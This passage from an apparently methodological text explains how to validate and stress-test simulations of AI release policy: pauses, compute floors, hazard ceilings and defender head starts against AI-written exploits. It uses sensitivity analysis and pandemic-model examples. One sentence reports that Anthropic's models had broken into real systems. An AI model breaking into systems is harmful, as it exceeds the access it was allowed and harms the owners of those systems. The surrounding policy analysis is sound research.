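A model with accurate inputs can still have the wrong rules. One test is whether it reproduces past adoption of AI, but a good fit to a few early years proves little. Suppose 5 percent of firms use AI in one year and 8 percent in the next. One logistic curve through these points levels off at 40 percent of firms and another at 90 percent. They predict 12.2 and 12.5 percent for the third year, a difference that a survey could hardly detect, but 32 and 50 percent for the seventh. The modeller should fit the model to the early years, test its predictions against the later ones, and check separately whether the simulated firms respond correctly to events such as a fall in price.

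Predicting a held-out release is a harder test. A modeller could use the Mythos Preview records to fit a model of early access, then fix every parameter before looking at what happened after Mythos 5.2 came out in November. The model would have to predict how many flaws defenders find, how many they patch within three months, and how many flaws attackers use. As with Deployment Simulation, its predictions should be more accurate than the assumption that the second release will go exactly like the first.

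A modeller can use the pauses of 2026 to test how simulated companies behave. The modeller would give the simulated OpenAI only what the real company knew in July, then check whether it stops the same activities, moves the freed compute to the same uses, and restarts at the same time as the real company. The simulated rivals should likewise speed up, slow down or carry on as the real ones did. This requires weekly records of compute use, which the companies would have to share.

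The causes of real events are harder to separate. Anthropic paused some of its training in the same summer as OpenAI, but did so after its own models had broken into real systems. Its pause is therefore poor evidence of how a company responds when a rival stops. *The Transparency Imperative* (Belfrage, Lorig and colleagues, 2025) also recommends evaluating the real policy alongside the simulated one. If OpenAI restarts later than in the simulation, the model may be wrong about OpenAI, or the company may have carried out a different pause from the one simulated.

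Two weeks is also too short to test the pacing model's main claims. In that time, compute grows by about 5.5 percent, so research after the restart would be 2.7 percent faster than without the pause. That difference is too small to find in public data. A two-week pause can't show how much knowledge a year of safety research would produce either.

The hazard of catastrophe is almost impossible to check. By the same arithmetic as for a stage without incidents, five years without a catastrophe rule out only a constant hazard above 5 percent a month, about Gan's ceiling. Confirming the scenario's starting hazard of 0.0047 a month would require running the same AI system for 53 years without a catastrophe. Tests of adoption, patching and company behaviour can expose a bad model, but passing them wouldn't make its probability of catastrophe reliable.

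### Documenting the model

Other people need to be able to rebuild a model and find its mistakes. The best-known standard for describing agent-based models is ODD, which stands for Overview, Design concepts and Details. For a model of staged release, the three parts would contain roughly the following:

| Part | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Purpose, agents, their variables, the time step and the order of events | Firms, workers and a regulator; steps of one month; the regulator reads reports before firms decide whether to adopt |
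| Design concepts | How agents decide, learn and interact; what is random; which results the rules produce without stating them directly | Firms learn from similar firms; AI errors are random; unemployment results from hiring and dismissals |
| Details | The starting state, outside data and every equation | Each firm's size and cash; monthly prices of AI services; the rule for dismissing a worker |

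Details such as the order of events can change the result. If firms adopt before the regulator reads the month's reports, a dangerous system gets another month of new users. Two programmers working from an ordinary description of the model might choose different orders without noticing.

ODD explains how a model works but doesn't show that its numbers are sound. Belfrage and colleagues list a separate framework for documenting parameters, and they also want modellers to record how they tested the program and the results. They examined 34 publications about agent-based models made with policymakers and concluded that such models are often inadequately documented. For language-model agents, the documentation should also include the exact model version, its settings and the full instructions, since a later version may make different decisions.

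Belfrage and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that the program does what the modeller intended, from validation, which checks that the model fits the real world. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* does well on verification. Gan calculates the effect of a pause in two ways, and the results agree to within a billionth. This check is especially important because Anthropic's Claude wrote the simulation code under Gan's direction. Gan also provides a version of the model that readers can run in a browser. But both calculations use the same fitted yield, so their agreement isn't evidence that the yield is right.

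Modellers should publish the code, the source of every parameter, and the fits that failed. Suppose a modeller tries ten versions of how firms respond to a delay, and one happens to match last year's adoption. If the modeller reports only that version, the match looks like a successful test. Readers who also see the nine failures will want the version tested on another year before they trust it. Modellers should also report versions that fit equally well but favour a different policy, such as one with a lower safety yield that still reproduces the assumed 40 percent.

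## Testing whether the ranking of policies holds

A simulation can get the size of an effect wrong and still rank the policies correctly. If a model understates the danger of every policy by half, the ranking stays the same. A government choosing between policies therefore needs less accuracy than a forecaster, but it needs to know which assumptions would change the ranking. To find them, the modeller changes the random events, then the inputs, and finally the rules of the model.

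### The same start and the same luck

Suppose a staged release causes $40 million of losses in one run of an agent-based model, and an immediate release causes $50 million in another. Staging may have prevented the extra losses, or its run may have had fewer attacks by chance. To find out, the modeller runs both policies from the same starting state with the same random events.

*Eco3S* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that saves the state of a simulated society at a checkpoint, so that a researcher can resume from that point under a different policy. Zhang and colleagues also split one simulated history into branches, changing the environment while keeping the people and their decision rules the same. The split has to come before anyone hears about the policy. If companies learn in month 3 that a pause will begin in month 6, they may rush to finish their training runs,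 and a comparison that starts from month 6 would leave out that rush.

Sharing random events also saves runs. If X and Y are the losses under two policies, the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 · Cov(X, Y)

Suppose losses have a standard deviation of $10 million under each of two policies. If the modeller simulates each policy with separate random events, the difference in losses has a standard deviation of about $14 million. If both policies face the same random events and their losses have a correlation of 0.9 as a result, this falls to about $4.5 million, and the modeller needs only a tenth as many runs to estimate the average difference with the same precision.

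The program should keep a separate list of random numbers for each kind of event. With a single list, one fewer attack under the staged release would shift every later number, and the two runs would soon have little in common. Even with separate lists, runs with language-model agents match less closely, because the agents may answer the same question differently. Wei and colleagues run each scenario five times. In the example above, five matched pairs would leave a standard error of $2 million, so a difference of $4 million could still be due to chance.

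### Separating chance from uncertain inputs

Repeating a run with the same inputs shows how much chance matters. It doesn't show how much the result would change if the inputs were wrong. For an outcome Y and a set of inputs θ, the total variance is

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | θ]) + E[Var(Y | θ)]

The first term is the variance of the average result across sets of inputs, and the second is the average variance from chance when the inputs stay the same. A modeller can estimate both by drawing, say, 200 sets of inputs and running each set 30 times. Running each set 3,000 times would make the averages very precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about the inputs.

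Pandemic modellers have handled this in different ways. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* considers both limited knowledge of the inputs and the randomness of the model. *Long-term vaccination strategies to mitigate the impact of SARS-CoV-2 transmission* runs each scenario 50 times in a simulated population of 1 million and reports the medians. Its modellers compared the strategies in a range of scenarios rather than drawing the inputs at random, because the future of the virus was so uncertain that random draws would have made the results look misleadingly precise.

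The same objection applies to the safety yield. Drawing it from an invented distribution would produce an exact percentage of runs in which a pause is best, but that percentage would mean little. Reporting the yield at which the pause stops being best is more useful.

### A pause that stops helping

The simplest test changes one input at a time. *The impact of human behavioral adaptation stratified by immune status* does this for a model of COVID-19 in South Korea and ranks the inputs by how much each changes the number of infections. It varies inputs that lack reliable data by 25 percent in each direction. Varying the safety yield by the same percentage would give a range of 0.065 to 0.108 a month, which excludes all the lower yields from the alternative fits in the previous section.

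Changing one input at a time can also miss a reversal. Under the pause formula derived earlier, a pause of δ months leaves a cumulative hazard of

H = w · (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m + A · e^(−mδ)

Here w is the monthly hazard of standing still, m is the safety knowledge gained each month, and A is the hazard still ahead. With A at 1.386, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent without a pause. The table gives the probability with a 12-month pause:

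| | w = 0.00235 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.0861 | 40% | 71% | 86% |
| m = 0.034 | 61% | 85% | 94% |

At the fitted yield, the pause stops helping when w exceeds 0.119. Raising w to 0.1 or lowering m to 0.034 doesn't reverse the result on its own, but doing both makes the pause harmful.

The table holds A fixed, but in the full model w and A change together. On the full-speed path, w reaches 0.088 at month 16, when A has fallen to 0.914. A pause at that point raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to nearly 77 percent. Someone who raised w to 0.088 but left A at 1.386 would conclude that the pause lowers the probability to 68 percent.

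If every AI system is more dangerous than the modeller thought, w and A rise in the same proportion, and the pause still helps. Varying the two separately therefore tests the more specific claim that today's system is unusually dangerous compared with later ones.

### Screening and sharing out the uncertainty

Morris screening finds the important inputs at a fairly low cost. It starts from a random set of inputs, changes one of them by a fixed step, records the effect on the outcome, then changes the next one without undoing the first. The effect of input i is

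d_i = [Y(x + Δe_i) − Y(x)] / Δ

where x is the current set of inputs, Δ is the size of the step, and e_i means that only input i moves. With k inputs, one such walk takes k + 1 runs. Twenty walks through ten inputs take 220.

The average size of an input's effects, ignoring their sign, measures its importance. If the signs were kept, an input that adds 10 points of risk in half of the walks and removes 10 in the other half would average out to zero and appear to do nothing. The standard deviation of the effects shows whether they depend on the other inputs or on where the step starts. In the pause table, for example, raising w from 0.00235 to 0.1 adds 31 points at the higher yield and 24 at the lower.

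Landolt and colleagues screened the five weekly success rates in the defender-first model. The rates for testing and writing patches had the largest effects on successful attacks and on the defender's welfare. The standard deviations of the effects were about as large as their averages, so how much each rate matters depends heavily on the others.

The rate at which attackers turn a patch into an exploit had the smallest effect, because an attacker who is slow at studying patches can write an exploit from scratch about as quickly. Exploits built from patches may still be common. Screening can therefore make one route to an exploit look unimportant because attackers can use another. It can also miss a narrow range of values in which the outcome changes sharply.

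Variance-based indices measure how much of the uncertainty each input causes. The first-order index for input i is

S_i = Var(E[Y | x_i]) / Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the output variance that input i explains by itself. The total index also includes the share from its interactions with other inputs. Estimating both indices for ten inputs with the usual method and 1,000 base samples takes 12,000 model runs.

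If the two values of m in the table are equally likely, and so are the first two values of w, then w explains 70 percent of the variance in the probability of catastrophe, m explains 29 percent, and their interaction explains 1 percent. But a government may only want to know whether the pause makes things better or worse. It makes things worse in only one of the four cases, where w is high and m is low. For that yes-or-no outcome, w, m and their interaction each explain a third of the variance.

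An analysis of the predicted risk can therefore give almost no weight to the combination that reverses the decision. The modeller should apply these methods to the difference between two policies, or to which policy ranks first, as well as to each policy's outcome. The usual formulas also assume independent inputs, but w and A are not independent.

### Drawing all the inputs together

In Monte Carlo sampling, the modeller draws values for all the inputs at once from their ranges, runs every policy with those values, and repeats this many times, counting how often each policy ranks first. If the draws are purely random, some parts of a range may get too few. Latin hypercube sampling avoids this by dividing each input's range into as many equally likely slices as there are draws and using every slice once.

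Cornell University used this method when deciding how to reopen in 2020, before anyone had accurately measured several key inputs among students. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes how the modellers simulated infections under in-person teaching for 2,000 combinations of inputs, then fitted a linear model to estimate the effect of each input. A linear model is easy to interpret, but it can hide an effect that changes sign. The starting month of a pause has such an effect, because an early pause helps and a late one does harm.

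Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of success rates for each new AI model and solved the game again each time:

| New AI model and the one it replaces | Draws in which early access is best | Median window (weeks) | Middle 80 percent of windows (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, replacing GPT-4o | 87% | 25 | 8 to 36 |
| Opus 4.5, replacing o4-mini | 85% | 19 | 9 to 25 |
| Opus 4.6, replacing Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 | 2 to 15 |
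| Mythos Preview, replacing Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 | 9 to 15 |

The case for giving defenders some head start is more robust than the case for any particular length. The 80 percent figure also has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, because it comes from only 150 draws.

The rates of the old and new AI models were drawn independently, which may explain why early access wins least often for Opus 4.6. The average weekly chance of writing an exploit is 12 percent with Opus 4.5 and 14 percent with Opus 4.6, and the estimates overlap so much that the newer model comes out worse at writing exploits in about a third of draws, compared with only about 9 percent for Mythos Preview. When that happens, keeping attackers on the older model does little for defenders. Drawing the improvement from one model to the next, instead of two separate rates, would avoid the problem.

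### What the draws leave untested

All 150 draws use the same assumptions, such as a defender who can see the attacker's progress, a fixed cost of delay and a single flaw. Drawing more success rates won't reveal whether any of them is wrong.

Testing the structure means changing a rule and solving the game again. One such test adds a second flaw, which doubles the best window. The largest share of exploits that attackers make from patches also rises, from 21 to 54 percent, because an attacker can study the patch for one flaw while working on the other. Other useful tests would hide the attacker's progress from the defender or let attackers find a substitute AI model before the window closes.

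CovidSim, the epidemic model Imperial College used to simulate lockdowns, had the same limitation. *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) found that the model's output was most sensitive to 19 of its 940 inputs, and that the model magnified uncertainty about them by up to 300 percent. The British government relied partly on CovidSim in March and April 2020.

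Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) reports that three inputs caused half of the variation in the results: the disease's latency period, the delay before infected people isolated themselves, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The first is biological, but governments can influence the other two. In a model of AI policy, the equivalents of those two might be how fast maintainers repair software and how well companies comply. Modellers often fix these inputs at a single value.

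CovidSim also fitted the observed data badly. Edeling and colleagues concluded that modellers had to understand the effects of the model's structure and the chosen scenario, as well as measure the uncertainty in the inputs. A biased model may still rank two lockdowns correctly, but only if the bias affects both in much the same way.

### Ten versions of safety research

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests some of its structure by changing how safety research works. The table shows how much each rule changes the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, from 75 percent at full speed:

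| Version | Compute floors | Pause with safety research | Pause, all compute to customers | Ceiling on hazard | Lag on research models | Safety floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | −58.6 | −54.8 | −12.3 | −10.5 | −6.8 | −29.1 |
| Quarter of the fitted yield | −15.3 | −20.8 | −6.4 | +24.5 | +12.1 | −7.4 |
| Half of the fitted yield | −34.7 | −35.0 | −8.2 | +20.8 | +6.4 | −14.9 |
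| 1.5 times the fitted yield | −68.1 | −65.5 | −16.7 | −60.1 | −20.3 | −41.0 |
| Yield triples as capability rises | −63.2 | −55.3 | −13.4 | −65.0 | −18.9 | −35.9 |
| Lessons lose half their value | −47.2 | −41.9 | −9.5 | +1.9 | +0.1 | −21.3 |
| Growing compute speeds up safety research | −70.9 | −67.8 | −16.6 | −73.7 | −36.0 | −43.7 |
| Safety compute is a fifth as useful for capability | −58.6 | −48.7 | −12.3 | +23.9 | −6.8 | −27.7 |
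| A quarter of the danger comes after takeoff | −60.3 | −54.3 | −11.2 | −19.8 | −12.4 | −30.2 |
| State hazard continues after takeoff | −64.3 | −55.5 | −11.8 | −52.3 | −29.8 | −32.9 |

Compute floors lower the risk by 15 to 71 points, and the pause with safety research lowers it by 21 to 68. Both help in every version because they put a lot of compute into safety research early, while the systems are still fairly harmless. The ceiling is much less reliable, adding 24.5 points of risk in its worst version and removing 73.7 in its best. The lag adds 12.1 points at worst and removes 36 at best.

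The ceiling and the lag delay a laboratory mainly near the end. This works well if research is more productive by then. The ceiling is the best of the six rules when the yield is three times the fitted value or when growing compute speeds up safety research. Late delay also helps more if danger continues after takeoff, because the knowledge gained at the end still protects people. But at half or a quarter of the fitted yield, the laboratory spends extra months with very dangerous systems and learns too little to make up for it.

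The ceiling fails for a different reason when safety compute also advances capability. Once the laboratory has stopped all other capability research, if it must slow down further to obey the limit, it has to cut safety research when it needs that research most.

The order of the two best rules also changes with the yield. Compute floors do better at the fitted yield, but the pause does slightly better at half that yield, so the order reverses just above half. The yield is below that point in all the alternative fits in the previous section. At a hundredth of the fitted yield, the floors raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 79.6 percent. Interpolating between these results suggests that the floors start to help at about 7 percent of the fitted yield.

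Gan adjusts every rule in each version to use 12 months of lead, which a government couldn't do without knowing which version is true. The adjustment matters little for the floors and the pause with safety research, which still lower the risk by 15.3 and 20.5 points, respectively, with their original settings at a quarter of the yield. But the ceiling with its original setting raises the risk by 20.1 points and uses 52 months of lead.

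The sign of the ceiling's effect can also depend on whether the modeller rescales the hazards. The table rescales them in each version to keep the probability at full speed at 75 percent. At half the fitted yield, the original ceiling then raises the probability from 75 to 81.6 percent. If the modeller leaves the hazards unchanged, weaker safety research raises the probability at full speed to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. Rescaling assumes that the AI systems are less dangerous than in the main scenario, so that the original estimate of 75 percent still holds, while leaving the hazards unchanged assumes that the estimate was too low. A modeller should report both results, because the evidence doesn't favour either assumption.

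None of the ten versions includes a rival. Compute floors do better than the pause with safety research when there is only one laboratory. But in Gan's runs with a rival country, the probability of catastrophe is 29 percent under the pause and 41 percent under a slightly stricter version of the floors. The comparison is inexact because the floors differ, but it suggests that adding a rival may reverse the order of the two best rules.

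### A takeoff twice as long

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* repeats some of its comparisons with the takeoff at full speed lasting 36 months instead of 18, and only one changes direction. When safety research has half its fitted yield, the ceiling now lowers the probability of catastrophe, but only slightly, by 0.3 points, where it had raised it by 6.6. At a quarter of the fitted yield, the ceiling still raises the probability by 15.6 points. If safety research yields nothing, compute floors still increase the danger, but by 1.7 points instead of 5.4.

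The best dates change much more. If half of the knowledge fades as capability rises, the best time to start a 12-month pause with safety research moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3. Starting at the best date instead of immediately gains only 0.03 points in the shorter takeoff and about 1 point in the longer one, so an early start is reasonable in both.

The longer takeoff also makes it easier to stay within both the hazard ceiling and the 12-month limit on delay. Learn-then-replay, in which a year of safety research comes before normal development, now needs 0.59 of the fitted yield to do so, instead of 0.69. The minimum for any policy falls from 0.57 to 0.50, so a government that can't rule out a yield slightly below half the fitted value still can't promise to stay within both limits.

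### Choosing when the order isn't settled

Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on the probabilities of the inputs, or even on the right model. One approach is to choose the policy with the best worst case. Another is to minimise regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best one available in the same version. The next table applies both to the ten versions:

| Rule | Worst case (points) | Average change (points) | Largest regret (points) |
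|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | −15.3 | −54.1 | 5.5 |
| Pause with safety research | −20.8 | −50.0 | 9.9 |
| Safety floor | −7.4 | −28.4 | 31.4 |
| Pause, all compute to customers | −6.4 | −11.8 | 57.1 |
| Lag on research models | +12.1 | −11.2 | 51.8 |
| Ceiling on hazard | +24.5 | −21.0 | 82.5 |

The pause with safety research has the best worst case, while compute floors have the smallest regret and the best average. A government that most fears weak safety research should choose the pause, and one that wants to stay close to the best choice, whatever turns out to be true, should choose the floors.

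This choice depends on which versions the modeller includes. If safety research yields nothing, the floors raise the risk by 5.4 points, while the pause lowers it by 4.9. Adding this case as an eleventh version raises the floors' largest regret to 10.2 points, just above the pause's 9.9, so both methods now favour the pause. Someone who prefers the floors could sincerely think a yield of zero is too unlikely to include. The modeller should therefore settle the list of versions in advance, as with the outcome measures, and include additions from people who disagree about AI.

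A gap of 0.3 points in regret is too small to rank these two rules, but the much larger gap between them and the ceiling is more useful. Under both methods, rules that start safety research early do far better than those that mainly delay the last stages.

A government can also choose a policy that adapts as evidence arrives, such as the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. But adapting to the wrong signal can do harm. The hazard ceiling, for example, adapts by slowing the laboratory when its systems become more dangerous, which can increase the total danger if safety research is weak.

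Adapting to the yield itself would be better. In the pause formula, a pause helps only if the yield exceeds w/A. Along the full-speed path, this threshold rises from 0.0017 at the start to about 0.014 at month 12 and 0.049 at month 15. If the yield is 0.034, pausing helps at month 12 but does harm at month 15. A government could therefore pause early on weak evidence that safety research works, but require much stronger evidence for a late pause.

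Nobody can yet measure the yield this precisely, so the simulated regulator should have only an estimate of it. Otherwise the adaptive policy will look better than any real version could be. Suppose the true yield is 0.034 and the regulator's estimate has a standard error of 0.02. In about 23 percent of runs, the estimate at month 15 will exceed 0.049 and the regulator will order a pause that increases the danger.
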